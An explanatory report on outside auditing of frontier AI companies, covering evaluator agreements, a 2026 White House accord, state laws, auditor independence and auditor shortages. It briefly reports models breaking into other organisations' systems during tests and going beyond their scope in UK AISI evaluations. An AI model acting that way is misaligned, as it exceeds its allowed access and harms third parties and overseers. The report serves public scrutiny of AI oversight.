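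Employees may be unwilling to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a copy of a CNBC article. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Anthropic, by contrast, has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

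Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger than OpenAI's agreements and gives METR close to the access an AAL-2 audit requires. OpenAI's agreements allow deep access in some areas but cover much less of the company. They may still produce more useful technical results, because Apollo's four months on one question could reveal more than a general inspection would. CNA notes that both companies had sought significant power over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

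### The White House accord and state laws

OpenAI said its four agreements support its existing commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business also signed the accord.

At a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies set the deadlines as the end of 2026 for hiring auditors and 31 January 2027 for a committee to review compliance. CNA reports that they also agreed to announce by the end of 2026 how they would stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum internal standards for these controls by 31 January.

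A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards the auditor will apply. It writes those standards itself, and a committee of its own board judges whether it has complied. This could still work if the auditor is allowed to publish a poor result, since customers and investors would notice. If only the board sees the result, outsiders will learn little more than they do now.

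*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while the state gains powers to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, and Illinois's law, SB 315, also provides for outside audits. A separate California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing certain audits, and would have let the public report misconduct by auditors.

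A register could expose dishonest auditors, but auditors also need standards for what companies should do. Brundage and colleagues note that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require companies to have policies. Under such a law, a company with weak policies could pass an audit by following them. The proposal calls for a non-profit body modelled on the one that has overseen American financial auditors since the Enron scandal. It would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and take away the credentials of bad ones. The government would have final approval of the standards. Until that body exists, governments could require audits of any company that wants to sell them AI for uses such as health and defence.

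### Will an invited auditor be lenient?

Failures in financial auditing give good reason to worry about whether auditors can reliably check AI companies' claims. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before €1.9 billion turned out to be missing. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures on auditors' dependence on a few large clients.

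That explanation only partly fits Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue. But more than half of that was for work other than auditing, and Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who handled its account than to the firm as a whole. Some professions treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. Enron was well below either limit. Such limits may also be impractical for frontier AI, because an auditor with six equally large clients would get about 17% of its fees from each.

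An experiment with pollution audits gives clearer evidence that payment matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied a random group of factories whose auditors were instead assigned by lot and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements to check them. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one helped, but it suggests that better incentives can make auditors much more honest.

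METR answers the objection about payment by not accepting compensation for its risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little danger of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR saw additional confidential material and concluded, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this claim. This did not mean that METR thought the danger was high. A lenient reviewer could easily have approved the report, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have stopped working with METR because of the criticism.

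One critical review doesn't prove that evaluators are generally tough. Even evaluators that refuse payment depend on companies to invite them to test unreleased models. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but banks can't choose or dismiss those inspectors.

Other outside organisations may have even closer ties to AI companies. Zvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence. But an organisation that mainly helps a company's researchers improve their models is closer to a consultant than an auditor, and combining those roles contributed to the Enron scandal.

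Several changes would make leniency less likely. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and the companies they audit. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company. They cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings. The Gujarat experiment suggests a larger change, in which companies would pay into a common fund and somebody else would assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues asked for progress on such alternatives by the end of 2026, before companies and auditors got used to the present arrangement. In October, CNBC still listed funding as an unanswered question.

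### Are there enough auditors?

Even an honest auditor can read only a limited amount of material. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

By its own figures, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs to find the six in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs, chosen at random, would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, so she would need software to search the rest.

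The software can make mistakes too, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack found. An auditor could estimate how much it misses by hiding known examples of misbehaviour among the records and counting how many it finds. Finding 18 out of 20 would suggest that it misses roughly one in ten, though real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the auditor's examples.

Auditing also requires knowledge of models, computer security, biological weapons and how companies make decisions, and few people know all of these subjects. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists for each part and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest training academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. A formal accreditation scheme would help clients recognise competent auditors.

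Many people with the relevant experience are hard to call independent, because they hold shares in AI companies, used to work for them or may soon do so. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI and another now works for the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves spread knowledge that the state badly needs, and a rule that kept former employees out of auditing for several years would shrink an already small profession. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit.

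Auditors' own tests can also go wrong, as UK AISI's did when models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond their scope. An evaluator that runs dangerous models with few safeguards needs much the same containment as the models' developers, which a small non-profit may struggle to afford. A lawsuit could also ruin the evaluator, for example one from a developer whose share price falls after a bad report. Legal protection for auditors who follow good practice would help, but if it went too far, the victims of a careless audit might have nobody to sue.

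The accord's deadline makes the shortage more urgent. All six companies were due to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and METR was already working at two of them. Brundage and colleagues had warned in January that demanding more audits than the profession could supply would encourage people to cut corners. A company that can't find a good auditor in time may meet the deadline by hiring a poor one.
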